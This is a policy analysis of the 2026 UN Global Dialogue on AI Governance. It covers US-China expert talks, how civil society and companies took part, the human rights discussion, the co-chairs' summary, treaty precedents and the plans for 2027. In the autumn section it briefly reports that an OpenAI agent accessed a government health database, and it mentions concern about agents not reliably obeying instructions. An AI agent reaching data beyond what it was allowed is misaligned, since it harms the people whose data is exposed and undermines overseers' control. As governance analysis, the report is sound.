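Track II members cannot commit anyone, which is the usual objection to the format. But the 2024 talks failed despite their official status, partly for lack of the preparation that unofficial experts can provide. Edelman argues that track II will never have better access than official talks but may produce better ideas.

Critics can also object that the participants are too close to their governments. Fu Ying, the founding chair of CISS, is a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In Xiao and colleagues' collection, Xiao praises China's openness to cooperation and asks only Washington to change its mindset. Readers should not treat that as independent analysis. But some closeness helps the talks, because a Chinese scholar without access to officials could not explain their worries or report back to them.

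Verification is the most serious problem. Satellite photographs of a missile silo cannot show whether a person or a program approves a launch. Even if an inspector could examine the software, engineers could change it the next day. Sun accepts that the difficulty of verification and a lack of trust limit what the two countries can agree to on nuclear weapons. The incident channel has a similar weakness, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to claim it was an accident.

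Such promises can still be useful. Each government has its own reasons to keep a faulty program from starting a war, so it may follow a rule on human control even if nobody checks. Verification matters more for limits that would require a country to give up a military advantage, and the experts have not publicly agreed on any of those.

Evidence of the group's influence is weak, and most of it comes from the two institutions that run the talks. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons fits the experts' work on military limits, but there appears to be no public evidence that their work led to it. The experts can be credited with the glossaries more confidently, though these are a smaller achievement.

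### What about everyone else?

At the June conference, someone told Edelman that the world needs an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He saw the appeal but doubted that an international body could keep up when national governments were already struggling. He also pointed out that private companies developed most AI, so states don't have the monopoly on it that they have on nuclear weapons. He expected US-China talks to remain at the forefront.

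Sun denies that the aim is a "G2" in which two powers decide for the rest. He wants the two governments to take the nuclear principle to Britain, France and Russia, and then to the UN. The incident channel, however, includes only the United States and China. A warning about a runaway agent would be as useful to Kenya as to the United States, but neither government appears to have promised to share such warnings with other countries.

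## How much say did companies, researchers and civil society have?

Companies, researchers and civil society groups could speak at almost every stage of the Dialogue, but governments had already set its topics and two ambassadors wrote its outcome. Outside groups seem to have had the most success when they asked for things that many governments already wanted. Several civil society coalitions wanted bans on the most harmful uses of AI, but none of the four areas of convergence reported by the co-chairs includes a ban.

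### The ways to take part

An organisation could send a written submission, join a consultation, apply to co-lead a thematic discussion, register to speak, or organise a side event. In its written submission, the Centre for Communication Governance (2026), a research centre in Delhi, answered the form's questions about what would make the first Dialogue a success and which of the seven topics to prioritise, with up to 300 words to explain the choice.

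Outside groups had much less control over the agenda, which the General Assembly and the co-chairs, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, set. The co-chairs also chose the co-leads. According to the United Nations, governments applying for these places had to offer a head of state, a minister or someone of similar standing, while other groups could offer a senior representative. The four co-leads from outside government were unusually influential because they helped run a discussion and report its results to the full meeting.

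Researchers also had a say through the Panel, which had an hour to itself on the opening morning. No company or civil society group had its own hour. Panel members later spoke in the thematic discussions as well.

In the plenary, governments had three and a half hours for statements and everyone else had one hour. The thematic discussions were more balanced. In the one on human rights, the organisers planned to alternate between governments and other speakers. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, nineteen people spoke from the speakers' list: six for governments, eight for civil society or research groups, four for UN or other intergovernmental bodies and one for a company.

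Another five did not come forward when the chairs called them. Some of them may not have known they were on the speakers' list. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions later asked the UN to tell speakers explicitly when they are on it. Linda Bonyo of Lawyers Hub, who co-led the discussion, said that one AI worker who was due to attend could not get a visa. She asked rich countries to be open about the algorithms that help them decide who may travel.

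Side events gave groups more freedom to choose their subject. In *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, Richardson (2026) described three that she attended on 7 July, including one on disinformation. But the programme had no slot for bringing the side events' conclusions to the plenary.

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which works on the legal rights of civil society, welcomed the fact that governments, companies, journalists and academics met in the same room instead of separately. That is an improvement on meetings where governments negotiate behind closed doors, although including other groups was easier because the Dialogue involved no negotiations.

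### Which companies spoke?

The table lists some of the company speakers in the thematic discussions.

| Company | Speaker | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yossi Matias, vice-president | Opportunities |
| Alibaba Cloud | Wang Jian, founder | Opportunities |
| Yellow.ai | Rashid Khan, co-founder | Opportunities (co-lead) |
| Microsoft | A researcher, speaking as a Panel member | AI divides |
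| Credo AI | A co-founder | Safety |
| KT, a South Korean telecommunications company | A vice-president | Human rights |
| Universal Music Group | A public affairs official | Human rights |

These were fairly senior people, but of the three developers with the strongest public models, only Google is in the table. Nobody from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic spoke in the human rights discussion, although much of it concerned systems like theirs.

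The largest AI companies can reach governments without the Dialogue. Their executives joined national leaders at the G7 summit in June, and a new AI for Good commission brings chief executives together with heads of state, according to Tanner and colleagues. Stokel-Walker reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council in September. Few civil society groups have comparable access, so equal speaking time in Geneva did not give them as much influence as the companies.

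### The discussion on human rights

The UN human rights office and the World Bank prepared the fourth thematic discussion, which Bonyo led with Spain's digital minister, Óscar López. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened it by asking why regulation for the public good was "even up for debate".

Türk also defined human oversight as requiring a named person with the authority, competence, time and independence to oversee the system, and the power to change its decisions or stop it. The Panel had complained that nobody had turned oversight into something an inspector could measure. Türk's definition partly meets this complaint, because an inspector can check whether a welfare office, for example, has named such a person, though checking whether that person has enough time for each case would be harder.

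Morocco's minister explained why AI agents make responsibility difficult to assign. When three people share a job and it goes wrong, investigators can ask what each of them did. With a chain of agents, they may not be able to find the step where the mistake happened. She proposed three duties for public services that use agents:

- keep a record of which agent does what;
- name a person who is responsible for all questions about rights;
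- offer redress quickly enough to keep up with the system's decisions.

KT's vice-president described a similar problem at his company. Its executives review the safety of AI products before release, but its agents may have to work with agents from companies that define risk differently, so he wanted a common standard.

Nighat Dad, who founded the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, was much more critical of companies. She said they assess risks to human rights mainly where the law requires it, above all in the EU, then launch the same product elsewhere without an equivalent assessment. Her foundation's helpline has recorded more than 23,000 cases of online abuse in ten years. She complained that companies consult groups like hers only after launch, and that experts treat these groups' records as anecdotes.

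Alvitta Ottley, a Panel member, said in the same session that researchers know little about how AI affects children's learning or doctors' decisions. One reason is that ethics rules limit experiments on children. Dad's helpline records cannot show how common a harm is, because only people who know about the helpline call it. But researchers could use the records to choose which harms to study, and companies could use them to design tests.

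The organisers also surveyed the audience, whose main concerns were accountability and AI's effects on children. Their top priority for the next two years was clear legal obligations and red lines (absolute prohibitions). But people who choose to attend a session on human rights are not typical of the whole Dialogue.

### What does human rights law already require?

Türk called international human rights law a "binding legal framework", and speakers from UN Women and the UN refugee agency made similar points. Human rights treaties bind the states that have ratified them, but the United States has not ratified the conventions on women's and children's rights, and China has not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights.

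The treaties mostly bind governments, which must control what companies do. Companies also have their own responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to look for harm that their products may cause, prevent it and help repair it. This process is called due diligence. The principles are not legally binding, although some countries have made parts of them law.

| Subject | Existing rule | What participants wanted added |
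|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | States must act against discrimination against women, including by companies | Compulsory gender impact assessments before launch |
| Privacy | States may not interfere arbitrarily or unlawfully | A ban or moratorium on biometric mass surveillance |
| Remedy | States must provide an effective remedy for violations | A responsible person and clear deadlines |
| Company conduct | Companies should carry out due diligence | Compulsory due diligence in every market |
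| Creative work | States must protect authors' moral and material interests | Consent and disclosure when developers train models on it |

The rule on remedies shows why existing law may not be enough. Suppose an algorithm wrongly stops a woman's disability payments. She has a right to challenge the decision, but she may not know that an algorithm made it, and she cannot prove an error without information from the company that built the algorithm. Jhalak Kakkar, who runs the Centre for Communication Governance, suggested that companies might have to show that their system did not cause the harm. This would help the woman considerably, but it could also make small developers liable when they did not cause the harm but cannot prove that.

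Some governments have gone further than the treaties. The Netherlands publishes a register of algorithms its government uses, and South Korea's new AI law requires operators of high-impact systems to assess their effects on fundamental rights. Poland praised the Council of Europe's convention on AI as the first binding treaty to bring AI under human rights law.

### Governments did not agree on the starting point

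Roberto Viola of the European Commission told the plenary that the EU's approach was "grounded in international human rights law" and that its rules intervene only where the risk is too high (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). He said the Dialogue's results would matter only if outside groups took part. He also complained that generative AI relies on the work of artists and journalists without paying them adequately, a position close to Universal Music's.

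The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, published a statement with more specific demands. It urged governments not to use AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or the targeting of journalists, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* reports that the coalition also called for human rights impact assessments, independent scrutiny and access to remedy, and wanted the Dialogue to connect existing UN processes instead of duplicating them. But the endorsers were current and former members of the coalition's advisory network, so the statement does not show that all 41 governments would accept each demand.

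*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars published by EJIL: Talk!, found that the words "human rights", "dignity" and "freedom" do not appear in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, the G77 and China, or the Group of Friends led by China and Zambia. The scholars concluded that a human rights approach to AI divides governments.

That is probably right, but a group can leave out a subject without opposing it. Uruguay, which delivered the G77's statement, called the protection of human rights "absolutely critical" when it spoke for itself. The G77's text contains only what 134 countries could agree on, and many of them hold views that go beyond it.

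### What business and civil society wanted

The International Chamber of Commerce, a global business organisation, coordinated a joint statement with seven priorities for governments. Its *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026) lists them as investing in energy and networks, improving access to data and compute, training people, supporting local companies, making their rules compatible, advancing safety and working more closely with business.

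Much of this overlaps with what developing countries requested, including the point that access to technology is not enough. The business groups wanted each legal responsibility for harm to fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. This is sensible in principle, but a developer and a hospital that uses its model may each argue that the other was better placed. The statement supports common safety tests, disclosure and redress for users, but does not mention human rights, red lines or compulsory assessments.

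A different version, AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), has no separate point on safety and instead calls for policies on how AI uses data. Its footer is dated June, so it may be an earlier draft. If so, the business groups added the safety commitments shortly before the Dialogue.

The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) contains the clearest account of civil society's criticisms. It covers a workshop that the Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance held on 8 July. Participants wanted to know how the Dialogue's organisers had selected contributors and what they had done with the submissions. They said the people most affected by AI were largely absent, and proposed a citizens' track with a published collection of cases that governments could use as evidence. They also said money was the biggest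 part of the AI divide for poorer countries, and complained that discussions of it rarely led to results.

Their most concrete proposal was for governments to agree on a few red lines, beginning with AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and to find signatories within a year. They also wanted developers to have a duty of "controllability", meaning that people can direct and stop a system. That duty would be hard to meet, because the Panel found no method that guarantees AI agents will obey instructions. A strict version could keep the most autonomous agents off the market.

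The workshop was part of a larger event with 180 participants, including 70 from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*. The workshop's conclusions are therefore better evidence of what civil society wanted than of what the three groups could agree on. López and Tammsaar attended and accepted some of the criticism. López acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. Tammsaar pointed to efforts to fund travel for people who could not afford it.

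### Did a proposal reach the Summary?

The demand for a basis in human rights law is one of the easiest to trace:

1. In May, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wrote in its submission that a successful Dialogue needed an agenda grounded in international law, including human rights law.
2. On 7 July, Türk and several other speakers said that this law already applies to AI.
3. On 31 July, the five civil society coalitions asked the co-chairs to say so explicitly in their Summary.
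4. In the third of their four areas of convergence, the co-chairs wrote that human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle", according to the UN Innovation Network.

The Summary mentions privacy, but that passage does not mention the law. This matters because a company can consider privacy and still decide that profit is more important, whereas a legal duty limits what it may decide.

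The five coalitions had even less success with red lines. They wanted the Summary to call for bans or moratoria and to give examples, such as social scoring, biometric mass surveillance and AI that makes biological weapons easier to develop. None of the four areas mentions a prohibition. Only one of the coalitions' examples, AI that enables lethal force, was partly outside the Dialogue's civilian mandate. Governments were also familiar with the idea of red lines. In the American-led resolution of March 2024, the General Assembly had called on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

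The business groups' main requests fared better. The four areas include skills, infrastructure and compatible rules. They also include the protection of children, which child rights organisations had demanded in a joint statement, World Vision's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026). But developing countries had also asked for skills and infrastructure, and Guterres and the EU had pressed for child protection, so the text does not show whether the outside groups changed anything.

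The co-chairs could reasonably leave out red lines, since they were describing where views converged and many governments had not supported any. But this approach favours requests that are already popular, and civil society groups often attend such meetings to raise unpopular ones. The UN could at least publish a list of the main proposals with the co-chairs' reasons for including or omitting each. Governments would not have to agree on anything, and the list would answer the question raised at the workshop about what happens to submissions.

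## What did the Dialogue produce, and what has followed?

The Dialogue's only official outcome was the Co-Chairs' Summary, a non-binding 18-page document that Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar released on 8 September 2026. On 23 November, António Guterres asked for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, but by early December there was no public sign that governments had begun to negotiate one.

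### What the co-chairs wrote

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that López and Tammsaar described how the first Dialogue went and where the process should go next. They also reported four areas of "emerging convergence". The table paraphrases the text that the UN Innovation Network published.

| Area | What the co-chairs wrote | What they left open |
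|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | AI holds great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity | Who does the weighing, and what follows if the risks are greater |
| Divides | Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment is essential | Who pays, and how much |
| Human rights and children | Human rights, and child protection in particular, must be considered at every stage of an AI system's life | Who has to consider them, and who checks |
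| International cooperation | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone | Which rules should become compatible first |

Few governments would object to any of this. In the fourth area, the co-chairs called the UN a "distinctive convening platform". Under that description, the UN would bring people together and others would make the rules.

Safety is the biggest omission from the four areas. Three of them match a theme of the Geneva discussions, but the theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI appears only as a call for interoperable approaches. None of them mentions tests, incident reports, frontier models or AI agents, although the Panel's main finding was that methods for testing AI are falling behind. Delegates in the safety discussion spent most of their time on compatible rules, which partly explains the gap. The four areas also omit the environment and the Global Fund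 for AI, both of which Guterres raised in his opening speech.

The co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The main thing governments share is a belief that cooperation is good, but they still have no answer to the question "cooperate on what?", which Armenia's deputy minister asked in Geneva.

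### How does it differ from a negotiated text?

When states negotiate a UN text, any delegation can object to a word, and the text usually gets weaker until nobody objects. But the wording that survives has some authority. Diplomats call it "agreed language" and reuse it for years, because a government finds it awkward to reject a sentence it has already accepted. López and Tammsaar drew on agreed language when they brought the titles of their themes closer to the wording of Resolution 79/325.

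Nobody can use the Co-Chairs' Summary in this way. If a country cites it in 2028 to support a resolution requiring developers to consider human rights throughout the AI life cycle, an opponent can answer that this was the view of two ambassadors.

The format also has advantages. The United States could not block the Summary, and the co-chairs could acknowledge disagreements between governments that negotiators tend to hide behind vague wording. Joris de Mooij, who wrote both of the Center on International Cooperation's assessments, says that including everyone in a process makes it legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on anything of substance. The first co-chairs avoided that problem by not seeking agreement, but their successors will have to.

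### How could a forum without power matter?

Many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue value it for its legitimacy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*. The UN is the only place where every country can help shape global rules. But legitimacy is useful only if it changes what somebody does. A forum like this could do that by giving governments shared evidence, a common vocabulary or compatible standards, by pressuring companies, or by making a later agreement easier to reach.

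Vocabulary is the route with the clearest recent success. A small group of experts worked out the definition of an AI system in the OECD's non-binding AI principles, and EU legislators then wrote a very similar definition into the AI Act, which carries large fines. The delegates in Geneva defined no terms in their two days, but Costa Rica's proposal to agree on shared terms by the 2027 meeting is a realistic goal for a forum of this kind.

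Compatible standards take longer, because several other bodies have to act:

1. Governments agree on what a term such as "serious incident" or "high risk" means.
2. Technical bodies write a test method that uses the term.
3. Laboratories in different countries run the test on the same model and check that they get similar results.
4. Each regulator decides to accept certificates from the others.

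The Dialogue could help with the first step and encourage the last. The second and third steps need engineers and several years of work, and organisations such as ISO and the AI safety institutes already do some of that work.

Pressure on companies is probably the weakest route, though it can work. For example, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as a voluntary standard in 2011, and in 2017 France made due diligence a legal duty for its largest companies. But six years is a very long time in AI, and developers have little to lose by ignoring the Dialogue. They signed their autumn commitments at the White House and in Paris, hosted by governments that can regulate them or buy from them.

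### What happened with climate change

The climate talks are the usual precedent for shared evidence leading to international agreements. The UN's weather and environment agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and the panel published its first report in 1990. That December, the General Assembly opened negotiations on a treaty. Governments adopted the binding UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, less than four years after the IPCC's creation.

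The treaty contained no binding limit on any country's emissions, though. Rich countries accepted limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. They might be higher still without the treaties, which at least required countries to report their emissions in a standard way, and there is no comparable reporting requirement for AI yet.

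The precedent also differs from the UN's work on AI in two ways. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which is slow and gives oil exporters a chance to weaken the text, but makes it hard for governments to dismiss the findings later. Governments don't approve the Panel's reports, so the Panel is faster and more independent but also easier to ignore. The second difference is that researchers have no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is, whereas every country can measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

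The most important difference is that the General Assembly decided in December 1990 to negotiate a treaty, and it has made no such decision about AI. The treaty depended on that decision, not on scientific reports alone.

The ozone treaties offer a precedent for binding rules on AI, but two conditions that helped them are missing. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised little more than research and cooperation. Two years later they agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol, which has since ended nearly all production of the chemicals that most damage the ozone layer. A few companies made most of those chemicals, much as a few companies build frontier models. But the largest producer, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes, and the American government supported the cuts. No AI developer has a safer substitute for frontier models that it would prefer to sell, and the United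 States opposes global rules on AI.

### The Internet Governance Forum

The Dialogue most closely resembles the Internet Governance Forum, which has met every year since 2006. Both are UN meetings open to governments, companies, engineers and civil society, and neither can make rules. The Forum's meetings have traditionally ended with a chair's summary.

After twenty years, the Forum's record is mixed. Participants have created well over a hundred national and regional versions of it, where officials and engineers who would otherwise rarely meet discuss the same problems, and the General Assembly made the Forum permanent in December 2025. But engineers' organisations, national legislators and large companies made the decisions that shaped the internet in those years, and it is hard to name a major decision that depended on the Forum. Whether the Dialogue survives is therefore a poor test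 of whether it succeeds.

The Dialogue has some advantages over the Forum, including its own scientific panel and a duty to seek common understandings among governments, but it is shorter and gives outsiders less influence over the programme. Civil society groups want the Dialogue's organisers to attend the Forum and consult a wider range of people there, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. This would cost very little and would reach people who already know what a yearly meeting without powers can achieve.

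### Two ideas for what the Dialogue should become

"Dialogue as Governance", a paper published by three legal scholars in October, describes the Dialogue as a "connective space" where people can compare and contest different approaches and, where appropriate, make them compatible. The scholars do not expect the Dialogue to replace the OECD, the G7 or national regulators. They add that dialogues "are not concurrent monologues" and that participants need at least a minimum shared understanding of the problem.

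The scholars looked for that understanding in the written statements. The recurring theme was access to AI technology, together with the ability to govern it. The EJIL: Talk! post says this theme suits the UN's work on development and could produce real commitments. The scholars did not find a shared understanding of human rights, which several large groups never mentioned, or of basic principles of governance. Participants often called for coordination but said little about where governments should deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

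They are probably right that access is the easiest subject to agree on, and the co-chairs' second area of convergence supports this. But agreement was easy partly because nobody in Geneva had to pay for anything, and it might not last if governments discuss which of them should contribute to a fund. Access also does nothing about the risks that only a few developers can create.

A more ambitious plan came from New York University before the Dialogue met. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) counted 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide and proposed bringing them together in a single "roadmap". Governments would prepare its six annexes over the first two Dialogues.

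| Aim | Annex | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Frontier AI evaluation | Common tests, shared risk categories, thresholds for disclosure |
| Manage risks | Information integrity | A declaration on authentic content, elections and the duties of platforms |
| Share benefits | Access to infrastructure | Regional centres, shared compute, multilingual data, a voluntary fund or credits |
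| Share benefits | AI in government | Minimum standards for purchasing, audits and human oversight |
| Align rules | Interoperability | Minimum documentation and templates for recognising each other's rules |
| Align rules | Institutions | Options for a council, a mechanism between UN agencies or an observatory |

Camelli and de Mooij want governments to negotiate the roadmap, but they describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format". Diplomats would therefore have to negotiate it elsewhere, most obviously in the General Assembly, which would first have to agree to do so.

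They argue that work on climate change, migration and health advanced only when governments combined scattered initiatives in one agreement with annexes. The climate record supports part of that claim, since the 1992 convention provided the framework for later agreements. But the countries that cut emissions most did so largely through their own laws and cheaper technology, so a single agreement is not the only way to make progress.

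The first Dialogue produced none of the six annexes. Camelli and de Mooij had warned that it "cannot be reduced to two days of scripted national statements". The plenaries mostly consisted of such statements, but the thematic discussions were better. Camelli and de Mooij also advised against a debate over technological sovereignty, which became one of the meeting's main disagreements. With two days and few staff, the organisers of the second Dialogue would do better to attempt one annex than all six. The annex on frontier evaluation would fill the largest gap in the co-chairs' four areas.

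### The argument over binding rules

Speakers from Luxembourg, Eswatini, Georgia and Iran raised binding rules or a legal framework in Geneva but had no time to explain how these would work, so the arguments for and against them have to come mostly from other sources.

The best argument for binding rules is that competition discourages governments and companies from acting alone. A government that requires strict safety tests on its own may worry that developers will launch their products elsewhere, and a company that delays a model for more tests may lose customers. If the same rule applies to everyone, following it puts no one at a disadvantage. On 16 September, Guterres similarly said that companies' voluntary pauses in development will not solve the problem if they are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails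 for AI* (2026). Within the industry, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported.

The most common objection is that a treaty binds only the countries that join it. A treaty without the United States and China would leave about 88% of the notable AI models of 2025 outside its members' direct control, by the Panel's count.

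This objection is serious but not decisive, because a treaty could regulate sales as well as development. The EU's AI Act already applies to American companies that sell in Europe. If a hundred countries required the same tests before a model could enter their markets, many developers would run them to keep their customers. Others might withdraw from those markets, which would hurt a small country much more than the EU.

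Critics also say that treaties are too slow for AI. The Montreal Protocol partly avoids this problem by letting its members tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote. The change then binds all members without a new round of ratification. Governments could write an AI treaty in the same way, with broad duties in the main text and technical thresholds in an annex that members update every year, but they would still need to agree on the main text first.

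PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), published on the Dialogue's opening day, argues that rivals can still reach an agreement, citing the example of nuclear energy. In 1953 Washington and Moscow seemed unlikely to let an international body near their nuclear programmes, but by 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency was operating, because both had concluded that they were safer if each could see what the other was doing. The article suggests that governments could use the UN80 reforms, a current effort to reorganise the UN, to create similar oversight of the companies that build AI.

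The International Atomic Energy Agency's history is less encouraging than that account suggests, because its inspectors mainly check countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia have never had to open their whole programmes to inspection. An AI agency on the same model would inspect data centres in countries such as Brazil but let the leading American and Chinese laboratories decide what to show it.

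Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (September 2025) named three weaknesses of the Dialogue and the Panel: lack of funding, rivalry between the United States and China, and difficulty of enforcement. A binding treaty would help only with enforcement, and the other two weaknesses would make one hard to negotiate.

### What happened in the autumn

The Center on International Cooperation reported that 128 speakers raised AI in the General Assembly's general debate in September, up from five four years earlier. A later UN article, Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), reports that 135 leaders raised it during the whole high-level week, up from three in 2017. The larger number may include speeches at other meetings that week. Both counts show that leaders' attention to AI has grown quickly,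 but a leader who mentions AI has not necessarily endorsed any rule.

On 23 September, France's foreign minister chaired a Security Council meeting on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France argued that the subject falls within the Council's remit because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

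The Security Council's involvement matters because only it can impose binding duties on every UN member. But it is unlikely to make AI rules, since the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

Smaller groups moved faster than the Dialogue. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, Stanciuc reported in The Next Web. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Co-Chairs' four areas cover neither subject. The sixteen signatories agreed on more than the 163 delegations in Geneva did, but neither the United States nor China was among them.

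### Guterres's one-year deadline

Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At its close, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries can learn from one another. AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) that he suggested starting with an agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

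The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed giving countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of chips, Xinhua reported. Such pools would need a donor, like the Global Fund.

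Bridgetown was more useful than Geneva in one respect, because participants there put capacity and safety in the same text. Many delegates in Geneva had treated them as separate subjects, and Orembo had complained that the safety agenda overlooks poorer countries. The two belong together because a country that lacks engineers cannot test a model or respond to an incident.

The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that he wanted governments to use the Dialogue and the Panel to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not say whether the resulting framework should be binding, although he again called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The contrast suggests that he would accept a voluntary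 framework for civilian AI, at least as a start.

A year is very unlikely to be enough time to agree on an AI treaty by November 2027. The climate convention took 17 months from the General Assembly's decision to the final text, and negotiators needed from January to August 2025 just to settle the details of a panel and a yearly meeting. Governments could feasibly agree on a short voluntary text with a few minimum tests and a common format for incident reports if they started soon.

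They would have to do most of the work without Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), just over five weeks after the summit.

### Plans for 2027

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| By May | The Panel's first comprehensive report | New evidence for the second Dialogue |
| 3–4 May | Second Dialogue, New York | Governments are supposed to have common understandings on priorities |
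| June | AI summit, Geneva | Next in the Bletchley series |
| September | Review of the Global Digital Compact | States may decide whether the Dialogue continues |
| November | End of the year Guterres proposed | Target for a framework on AI risks |

On 16 October, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs of the second Dialogue, according to the United Nations. The first Dialogue's co-chairs came from countries with a small part in the AI industry. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need and hosted the Seoul AI summit in 2024, so Cha will have more experience of the industry but will also have to set aside more national interests.

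Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors, because the common understandings need governments' agreement. Their text could have more authority than the Co-Chairs' Summary but even less content, since governments can now resist sentences they dislike. The easiest way to reduce that risk is to choose fewer subjects. In February, participants in a discussion of the Dialogue's priorities concluded that its agenda must be "selective and phased", according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026).

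Child protection is the obvious candidate because it stood out among the themes the first co-chairs highlighted, and both rich and poor countries support it. Incident reporting is another candidate. The United States and China have already agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, and the signatories of the Paris Call have also promised alerts. A common definition of a serious incident would therefore be useful even to governments that want nothing else from the UN.

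In the Center on International Cooperation's November assessment, De Mooij says he wants the new co-chairs to build their consultations around the Panel's work. This is sensible, because ministers in Geneva read out speeches they had prepared before they heard the Panel. If the co-chairs held a meeting on each of the Panel's thematic briefs, governments could question the scientists months ahead and arrive in May with positions on the evidence.

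Holding the second Dialogue in New York may make it hard for some delegates to attend. Chatham House warned in 2025 that meetings in Geneva and New York would create financial, travel and visa barriers for some participants, and African delegates complained about visas in July. The United States, the process's leading critic, will issue the visas for the second Dialogue. The organisers have at least scheduled the meeting back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development, so officials from poorer countries who are already coming to New York for one could stay for the other.
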